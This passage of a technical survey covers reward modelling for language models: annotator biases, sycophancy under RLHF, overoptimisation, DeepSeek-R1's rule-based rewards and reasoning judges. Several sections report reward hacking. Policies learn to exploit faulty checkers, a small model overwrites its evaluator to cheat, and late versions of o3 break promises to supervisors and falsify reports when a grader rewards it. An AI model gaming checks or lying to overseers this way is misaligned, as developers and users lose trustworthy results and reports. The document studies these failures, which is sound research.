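Later results for margins are mixed. Xie and colleagues tested both variants on their two small models. The margin version did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on both, and the scaled version did slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. They suspect that the strength labels were noisy. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids such labels by basing the margin on how much more easily the reward model predicts the text of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. In role-playing dialogues, this method ranked responses 13% better than plain Bradley-Terry,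 although it also added training pairs that the reward model had selected.

### Length, lists and jargon

Even a reward model that fitted its preference data perfectly would learn annotators' habits along with their judgement. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five such habits, each a response to one feature of an answer: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time. For each feature, they showed each of 100 pairs of answers, one with the feature and one without, to three people and four reward models.

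The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too.

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons, and Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for these patterns in a sample of 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The collection includes pairs judged by GPT-4, so people did not make all of these choices.

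Optimisation can turn a weak preference into a strong one even when the reward is fitted without error. If the responses were otherwise equal, a 54.4% preference for jargon would correctly give it a Bradley-Terry advantage of 0.18 points. Best-of-N would then always choose jargon, because it has the higher score. A policy trained with β at 0.1 would use jargon about six times as often as plain language, if the starting model used both equally. Some of the exaggeration that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured therefore comes from turning a probability into a single winner.

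Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed similar biases when they compared answers directly, without computing Bradley-Terry scores. The models chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This suggests that the biases don't depend on the Bradley-Terry fit, although they may come from the models' own preference training.

Changing the training data while keeping the same loss gives clearer evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response had one of the unwanted features, then retrained the reward models. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points each for lists and flattery, because the new pairs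 overcorrected models that had not favoured these features more than people did.

Some remedies target length specifically. One of them, ODIN (2024), gives the reward model two outputs. It trains one to absorb the effect of length and the other to be independent of length, and uses only the second to train the policy. This removes the effect of length on the reward even where a longer answer is better.

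### Agreement with mistaken users

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, often increases during RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this to comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. They take the log-odds of preferring the agreeing response in each such pair, then average over all the pairs. If this average is positive and the fitted model can reproduce the preferences exactly, the reward favours agreement on average.

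The strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, and only 5% prefer it in the tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.11, so the reward slightly favours correction even though a majority prefers agreement in most pairs.

How much a policy changes also depends on the starting model. Suppose agreeing with a false belief earns half a point more reward than correcting it, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. With β at 1, the best policy agrees 29% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it agrees 97%. A starting model that never agreed would not learn to do so, because there would be no such responses to make more likely.

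Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As N grew, selecting the best of N responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias towards sycophancy to the annotators. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Annotators may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

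Their remedy lowers the reward for responses that agree with a false belief, by just enough to keep sycophancy at the starting model's level. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible. The remedy requires a program that can detect such agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

### How overoptimisation happens

Even when a reward model's errors are random, choosing high-scoring responses selects for overrated responses as well as good ones. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both vary equally from one response to another. A response that scores 4 points above average is then typically 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error.

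In this simple case quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality starts to fall when the highest scores come from features that do harm in large amounts. For example, a reward model may have learned, correctly, that more detail is usually better, because the annotated responses were mostly too short. Training first makes the policy's answers more complete. Once they contain everything useful, further detail still raises the score but makes them worse to read. By then the answers are longer than any that annotators compared, so the data contains no comparisons that would correct the error.

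Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Testing every policy on people would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took their place. It labelled the comparisons for training smaller reward models, then judged the responses that scored highest under those smaller models. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

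Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 and returns to zero at 25. The smaller model's own score keeps rising. Policies trained by reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models gave higher peaks and weaker declines.

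DPO omits the reward model, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it and related methods deteriorate in a similar way as the policy moves far from its starting model.

### Larger reward models and fresh data

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of more comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence.

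The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and their simplified theory assumes that nothing is known about any other response. If true quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n responses lies at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. When every compared response could answer the prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow up to 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. The theory also implies that developers should let K grow with log M, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

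To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the gold model, from the same Nemotron line as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, against 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, though √log M did better in the tests on the larger models. There is therefore strong evidence that growth is slow, but its exact form is less certain. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

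Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models, or judges, were language models that read two stories and named the better one. At each step the policy wrote new pairs of stories, a judge picked the winners, and DPO trained the policy on the results. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. At those ratings, the final policy would win about 15% of comparisons with its own best earlier version.

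The policy in that experiment deteriorated because the judge never changed, even though every comparison used the policy's latest responses. New responses help only if someone corrects the judge's errors on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each further round helps less. Larger judges also helped, and among judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning, quality kept improving with size even when the judge was larger than the policy.

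Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a score only if they agree, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a practical way to account for uncertainty. Suppose three models give response A scores of 5, 1 and 1.5, and response B scores of 3, 2.8 and 3.1. A scores higher on the first model, but B is selected if each response is judged by its lowest score. This works against errors that differ between the models, but if annotators favoured flattery, all three models learn to favour it. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

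### Would another learned reward fail in the same way?

Overoptimisation requires only a reward with errors and enough optimisation pressure to exploit them. It can therefore happen even when Bradley-Terry correctly describes how people choose, although critics sometimes treat the exploitation of reward models as evidence against Bradley-Terry. In some of their experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so its assumptions held exactly, and the gains from more data were still roughly as slow as with error-free labels. Their upper limit also applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, whether or not it fits scores.

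Shapira and colleagues' main result on annotators' biases holds for any increasing, symmetric curve relating score gaps to preferences, not only the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve. Collecting ratings instead of comparisons would not help either if annotators gave flattering answers higher marks.

Regression on ratings avoids the infinite gap because its targets lie on a fixed scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, while those of the best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues compared how accurately the two kinds of reward model rank responses, but did not test how long each stays reliable as a policy trains against it. Whether bounded scores delay overoptimisation remains open.

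Of these faults, only the infinite gap and the bias towards distant pairs come from the fit itself, and other models based on score differences share both. Annotators' biases and overoptimisation affect learned rewards in general, including language models that grade responses against a rubric. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks when it trained its reasoning model R1 because of reward hacking, a concern that applies to every kind of learned reward.

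## Scoring a model's own reasoning with fixed rules

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone, without preference pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model became far better at reasoning, but that its answers were hard to read and its writing was limited. DeepSeek used preference pairs in the last stage of training its main model, R1.

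### What the rules check

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. OpenAI had begun InstructGPT's training with answers written by people, but DeepSeek skipped that step because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, without advising it how to reason.

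The reward combined an accuracy rule and a format rule with equal weight. The accuracy rule gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming tasks, it ran the code on a set of tests. The format rule rewarded responses that put their reasoning inside the tags.

Neither rule assessed the reasoning itself, so a response that reached the right number through a mistaken argument earned as much as one with a sound derivation. A mistaken argument is unlikely to produce the right answer when that answer is a long formula, but a guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. The supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions in the training data, alongside 26,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical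 proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

### Rewarding responses above the group's average

DeepSeek trained the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

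Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeek used groups of 16 responses. Suppose 4 are correct and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward cancels. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58.

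| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

The update therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct response and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. If all 16 responses are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, so developers need problems that the policy solves only some of the time.

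PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, also compares a response's reward with an expected reward, but it needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict that expectation. According to DeepSeek-AI, this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting and nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation and tuning.

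### The comparisons that remain

GRPO uses no annotators and fits no Bradley-Terry model, but it still compares responses. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) rewrite the numerator of the advantage formula as the average of r_i − r_j over all responses j in the group. In the example, each correct response scores 1 point higher than 12 others and the same as the rest, so its average is 0.75.

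When GRPO uses groups of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order of their rewards matters, as when an annotator marks the better response. Vojnovic and Yun show that, apart from the KL penalty, training then maximises the policy's chance of winning a comparison, as in Nash learning.

GRPO is also closely connected to DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that when rewards are only right or wrong, and ignoring GRPO's limit on the size of updates, each update is a weighted average over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The example has 4 × 12 = 48 such pairs. Each pair pushes the policy towards the correct response and away from the wrong one, as DPO would. However, GRPO weights all pairs from one group equally, while DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

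These comparisons avoid several of the problems from earlier sections. Each response gets its own reward before the algorithm compares it with others, so preferences can't form a cycle. Two correct responses tie, so nobody has to choose between them. A rule also need not mark down a correct solution for including checks of its steps, whereas Zhao and colleagues' AI annotator often did.

Fixed rules don't determine how much weight each question should get, though. A reward of 1 for every correct answer treats all questions as equally valuable, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards then changes their weights. In a group of 16 answers, a question that the policy solves once gets about twice the weight of one that it solves eight times. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

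### What R1-Zero learned

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human contestant scored about 38%. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3-Base's training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its ability.

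The responses grew longer during training, although no rule rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length, and both accuracy and length jumped, so part of the improvement came from having more room to reason.

V3-Base had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that some of the web pages in its data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen useful behaviors that the model already showed occasionally.

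Research on other models shows how much of the improvement after training can come from the base model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplified habits the model already had. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct the rest of a problem more than half the time when given the first 60%. A rise on an old benchmark after training with rule-based rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rules, unless a comparison shows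 that random rewards don't produce a similar rise.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including models that score individual steps. It cites the risk of reward hacking, the computing power needed to retrain such models, and the complexity that retraining would add to the training process.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 went back to preference pairs

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek's remedies included another rule that rewarded the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this rule kept the language consistent but made the model slightly worse at coding. Helpfulness was harder to turn into a rule, so for general questions DeepSeek trained a scalar reward model on 66,000 preference pairs.

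DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, compared the responses in those pairs in place of human annotators. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers averaged the results. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. They then trained the reward model with a pairwise loss, for which Bradley-Terry is the usual choice. R1's training therefore still used pairwise comparisons and a score fitted to them.

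DeepSeek trained a second reward model to judge safety, using single responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the final summary that users read, while the helpfulness model scored only the summary so that its scores would interfere less with the reasoning.

The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps and also used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek added general questions and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps, because it had found that longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. The *Nature* supplement shows one such run of about 700 steps, in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming contest problems fell. DeepSeek had already balanced the training pairs by length, but this did not prevent the reward hacking.

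### What each stage of training added

DeepSeek-AI tested R1 at several points in its development. In the table, ArenaHard is the AI-judged benchmark mentioned earlier, and the Codeforces rating measures performance in programming contests.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 53.6 | 1444 |
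| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of example solutions | 59.0 | 77.0 | 1534 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 73.2 | 1687 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 | 1746 |
| R1 | Rule-based and preference-based rewards | 79.8 | 92.3 | 2029 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points, while the ArenaHard score fell by almost 4. The final stage added 16.7 points on ArenaHard but only 1.7 on AIME. This suggests that skill at checkable problems doesn't automatically produce answers that a judge prefers, and that preference-based rewards help produce them.

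The table doesn't isolate the effect of preference-based rewards. The final stage used them only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, and the large rise in the Codeforces rating shows that other abilities were improving too. DeepSeek reports no version of the final stage without them. The largest gain on ArenaHard, 23.4 points from R1-Zero to Dev1, came with the example solutions. Those examples began as R1-Zero's reasoning. Annotators rewrote some of it in a more conversational style, a language model imitated their versions, and people checked the results. Part of the gain may reflect presentation, because the ArenaHard judge saw only the final summary, and R1-Zero's summaries gave little more than the answer.

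The training labels and the test scores also both came from AI judges. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the test. R1 could therefore have learned from the reward model to satisfy that style of judging, as well as to be more helpful. Human votes offer some reassurance, since R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena on 24 January 2025 in a ranking that corrects for style. But visitors voted only on the finished model, so we can't tell from their votes how much the last stage contributed.

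Making the model more usable may have reduced its reasoning ability somewhat. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the Chinese olympiad, compared with 78.8% for the finished R1, and 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5%.

### Where fixed rules run out

DeepSeek-AI names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, it used supervised examples from human annotators and the short period of preference-based training described above.

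Rule-based training, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has since spread widely. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on it. A computer can even check proofs, which DeepSeek had to leave out, if the model writes them in a formal language such as Lean. By late 2026, AI models had gone from school contests to solving open research problems in mathematics, some with computer-checked proofs. But the leading laboratories publish little about how they train these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of that progress came from rule-based rewards.

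Success at writing is still measured by comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, evaluates the model's Chinese fiction by counting how often it beat a rival's responses to the same prompts. The model won 81% of the comparisons on writing quality and 61% on following instructions. A rule could check a required length or rhyme scheme, but not which of two stories is better written. DeepSeek's later reasoning judges, covered in the next section, are one attempt to provide a reward for such tasks.

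### Correct answers that checkers reject

Even in mathematics, a fixed rule can fail to recognise a correct answer. An angle of 0.5π is the same as 90°, and 3 hours is the same as 180 minutes, but a program that compares text may mark one form wrong if the answer key uses the other. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. The checkers were compared with GPT-4o, whose judgements closely matched people's on a sample of 1,000.

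When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, 22% on the hardest dataset, and more than 40% on general science questions. This share also grew as models became stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

The effect of such errors on training depends on whether the policy can exploit them. Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong responses and rejects a share b of correct ones, at random. The average reward is then 1 − b for a correct response and a for a wrong one. The gap between them is

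J = 1 − a − b

compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves only this gap to learn from. As long as J is positive, the policy should still learn in the right direction, only more slowly. A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.86.

Policies can learn despite frequent random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But the formula doesn't predict every case. A Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

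A language model can recheck the answers that a rule rejects. When Huang and colleagues did this in training, the policy's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

But a checker that is more accurate before the policy is trained can produce a worse policy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model to check answers. It then accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, yet the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6. The policy had learned to write patterns that the checker wrongly accepted, so the reward kept rising while GPT-4o's assessment of the answers did not. Meaningless symbols or garbled text could make many such checkers accept a wrong answer. Checkers that gave a verdict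 without writing out their reasoning were much more robust.

### Wrong answers that checkers accept

Fixed rules also have exploitable errors, especially in programming, where the most common fault is tests that are too easy to pass. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker searched for incorrect fixes that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

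Egashira and colleagues tested how such a flaw affects training by adding artificial errors to an arithmetic checker. When the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to use the word and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage, because using it gave the policy too little advantage over solving the problem. In another experiment, the checker rejected correct answers in English, and the policy switched to Chinese.

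The results can be as bad when a policy can alter the checker. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Formal proofs are safer, but Lean can guarantee only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. An audit of five Lean benchmarks found some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

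Rule-based rewards can therefore be overoptimised, just as learned ones can, but their faults are easier to repair because a developer can inspect a rule and rewrite it. Gupta and Joshi report that better-protected checkers for AI agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' task success. Fixing the same kind of fault in a scalar reward model would require collecting new comparisons and retraining the model.

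### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a checker that makes no mistakes. If the checker rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that tries to satisfy the checker will behave identically to one that tries to do what the developer wants, so training can't favour either. Their behaviour differs only when the two aims conflict.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such conflicts on purpose in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while users prefer single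 ones. The documents for the other copy swapped the two preferences. If both copies then follow the grader's preference, the model is reward-seeking.

The researchers could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but a model might recognise the prompt as a test or disbelieve it. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but often failed for the model trained to please users.

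They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against EU law. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

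In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
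|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning in later versions explained the change.

They suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause, because tracking the grader is useful in almost any task that has one. A reward model is also a grader, and a policy can learn to tailor its outputs to it. The experiment had no matching run with preference-based rewards, so it can't show whether fixed rules encourage reward-seeking more than a learned reward model does.

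Flawed checkers may make the tendency stronger. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On a choice of coding style unrelated to cheating, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

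## Reward models that reason before they judge

Reasoning judges, also called generative reward models, are language models that write out an assessment before giving a score or verdict. They can supply a reward for tasks that fixed rules can't check, such as writing fiction. They replace the scalar reward model and usually the Bradley-Terry fit as well, but they still learn from comparisons.

### How DeepSeek-GRM scores a response

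*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reasoning judge built on Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. The judge reads a prompt with one or more responses and writes principles, which are criteria chosen for that prompt. For a bedtime story, these might include simple words and a calm ending. The judge then critiques the responses and gives each one a score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

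Good principles improve the scores, but a model doesn't reliably write them without training to do so. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on a hard set of chat comparisons hardly changed (75.9%, against 76.1% without principles). When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. They therefore trained the judge to write better principles.

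In the first stage of training, an older DeepSeek model judged each example three times. The researchers discarded every judgement that gave the highest score to the wrong response, and every example that the model judged correctly all three times. They fine-tuned the new judge on the rest. For some examples, they also told the older model the right answer in advance, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques.

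The second stage used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, with a fixed rule:

reward = 1 if the response labelled best gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise

Suppose the judge writes four judgements of the same pair of responses, with scores of 8–6, 7–5, 6–7 and 7–7 (the better response's score is first). The first two judgements receive a reward of 1 and the other two receive −1, because a tie counts as an error. Training then makes the text of the first two more likely, including their principles and critiques, although the reward depends only on the scores.

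### Preference labels as the answer key

Applying the rule requires a label for the best response, and preference data provide it. DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning used 237,000 examples, including NVIDIA's human comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference, the Skywork collection, and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-GRM thus uses preference labels as the correct answers for a reasoning task instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to them.

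The change affects what the judge learns. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Bradley-Terry training pushes the score gap toward 0.41, which corresponds to that 60%. A judge that always picks A matches a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, while one that picks A 60% of the time matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The rule therefore rewards always picking the response the majority prefers, however narrow the majority.

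The judge also gets the same reward for scoring two responses 7 and 6 as for scoring them 10 and 1, so its training doesn't fix what the size of a gap means. A policy trained on these scores would still respond to the size of the gap, as earlier sections explained.

### Sampling several judgements

A reasoning judge samples its text, so it can score the same responses differently on each attempt, whereas a scalar reward model gives a response the same score every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues add up the scores from many attempts. If three judgements give response A scores of 7, 6 and 8 and response B scores of 7, 7 and 5, A wins by 21 to 19, although the first judgement was a tie and the second favoured B.

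Since some judgements are poor, the researchers also trained a second network, itself a scalar model, to predict whether a judgement picks the response labelled best. Only the half of the judgements that this network rates highest are counted in the vote. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Judgements per example | All judgements vote | Best half votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
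| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Part of this gain only makes up for the randomness of sampling. When the judge always writes the most likely next word, a single judgement scores 69.9. The 32 votes beat that score by 1.1 points, or by 2.9 with the filter.

### Reasoning and Bradley-Terry on the same data

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model from the same base model, using the same comparisons. The next table compares the two models on each benchmark. PPE Preference consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, and PPE Correctness tests whether a model picks correct answers to checkable problems. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

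| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

The reasoning judge has the better average, mainly because of its 11-point lead on RMB. But the Bradley-Terry model predicted human votes more accurately, even when the judge had 32 attempts at each example. The Bradley-Terry model was also better at recognising correct answers, which is surprising because reasoning should help with that task. The researchers suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct solutions, while a judge has to reason well enough to check the solutions.

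*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model of the same name that reads two responses together and first classifies the task as reasoning or ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself and then compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria before choosing.

In one example, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response gives a long list that includes some atypical symptoms, and the other gives a shorter list with explanations. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the shorter list. A version trained without example judgements counted comprehensiveness in the longer list's favour.

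Stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 wrote those example judgements. They were given about 8,700 comparisons with their labels and explained why the preferred response was better. RM-R1 was then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for picking the preferred response and −1 for picking the other.

To measure what the reasoning adds, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on the same data to give only a verdict. It averaged 77.4% on three benchmarks, while RM-R1 averaged 81.2%. RM-R1 led by 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on RewardBench. This experiment shows the value of reasoning, but it doesn't show whether RM-R1 beats the standard approach on equal data, because the answer-only model was not a scalar model trained with a Bradley-Terry loss.

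### Adding reasoning to the Bradley-Terry model

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) tests that question directly. It compares scalar Bradley-Terry models with two kinds of reasoning judge, both of which exist as versions of Meta's J1. The pairwise version chooses between two responses, as RM-R1 does. The pointwise version assesses and scores each response separately, and is rewarded if the preferred one gets the higher score.

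Feng and colleagues argue that such right-or-wrong rewards discard a useful feature of Bradley-Terry training, which concentrates on the pairs a model gets wrong. Their method, Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), keeps this feature. The judge reads one response, writes an assessment and then says whether the response is good. BTPO averages the probability of a "yes" over the assessments the judge might write, and uses the result as the response's strength p in the Bradley-Terry formula, p_A / (p_A + p_B).

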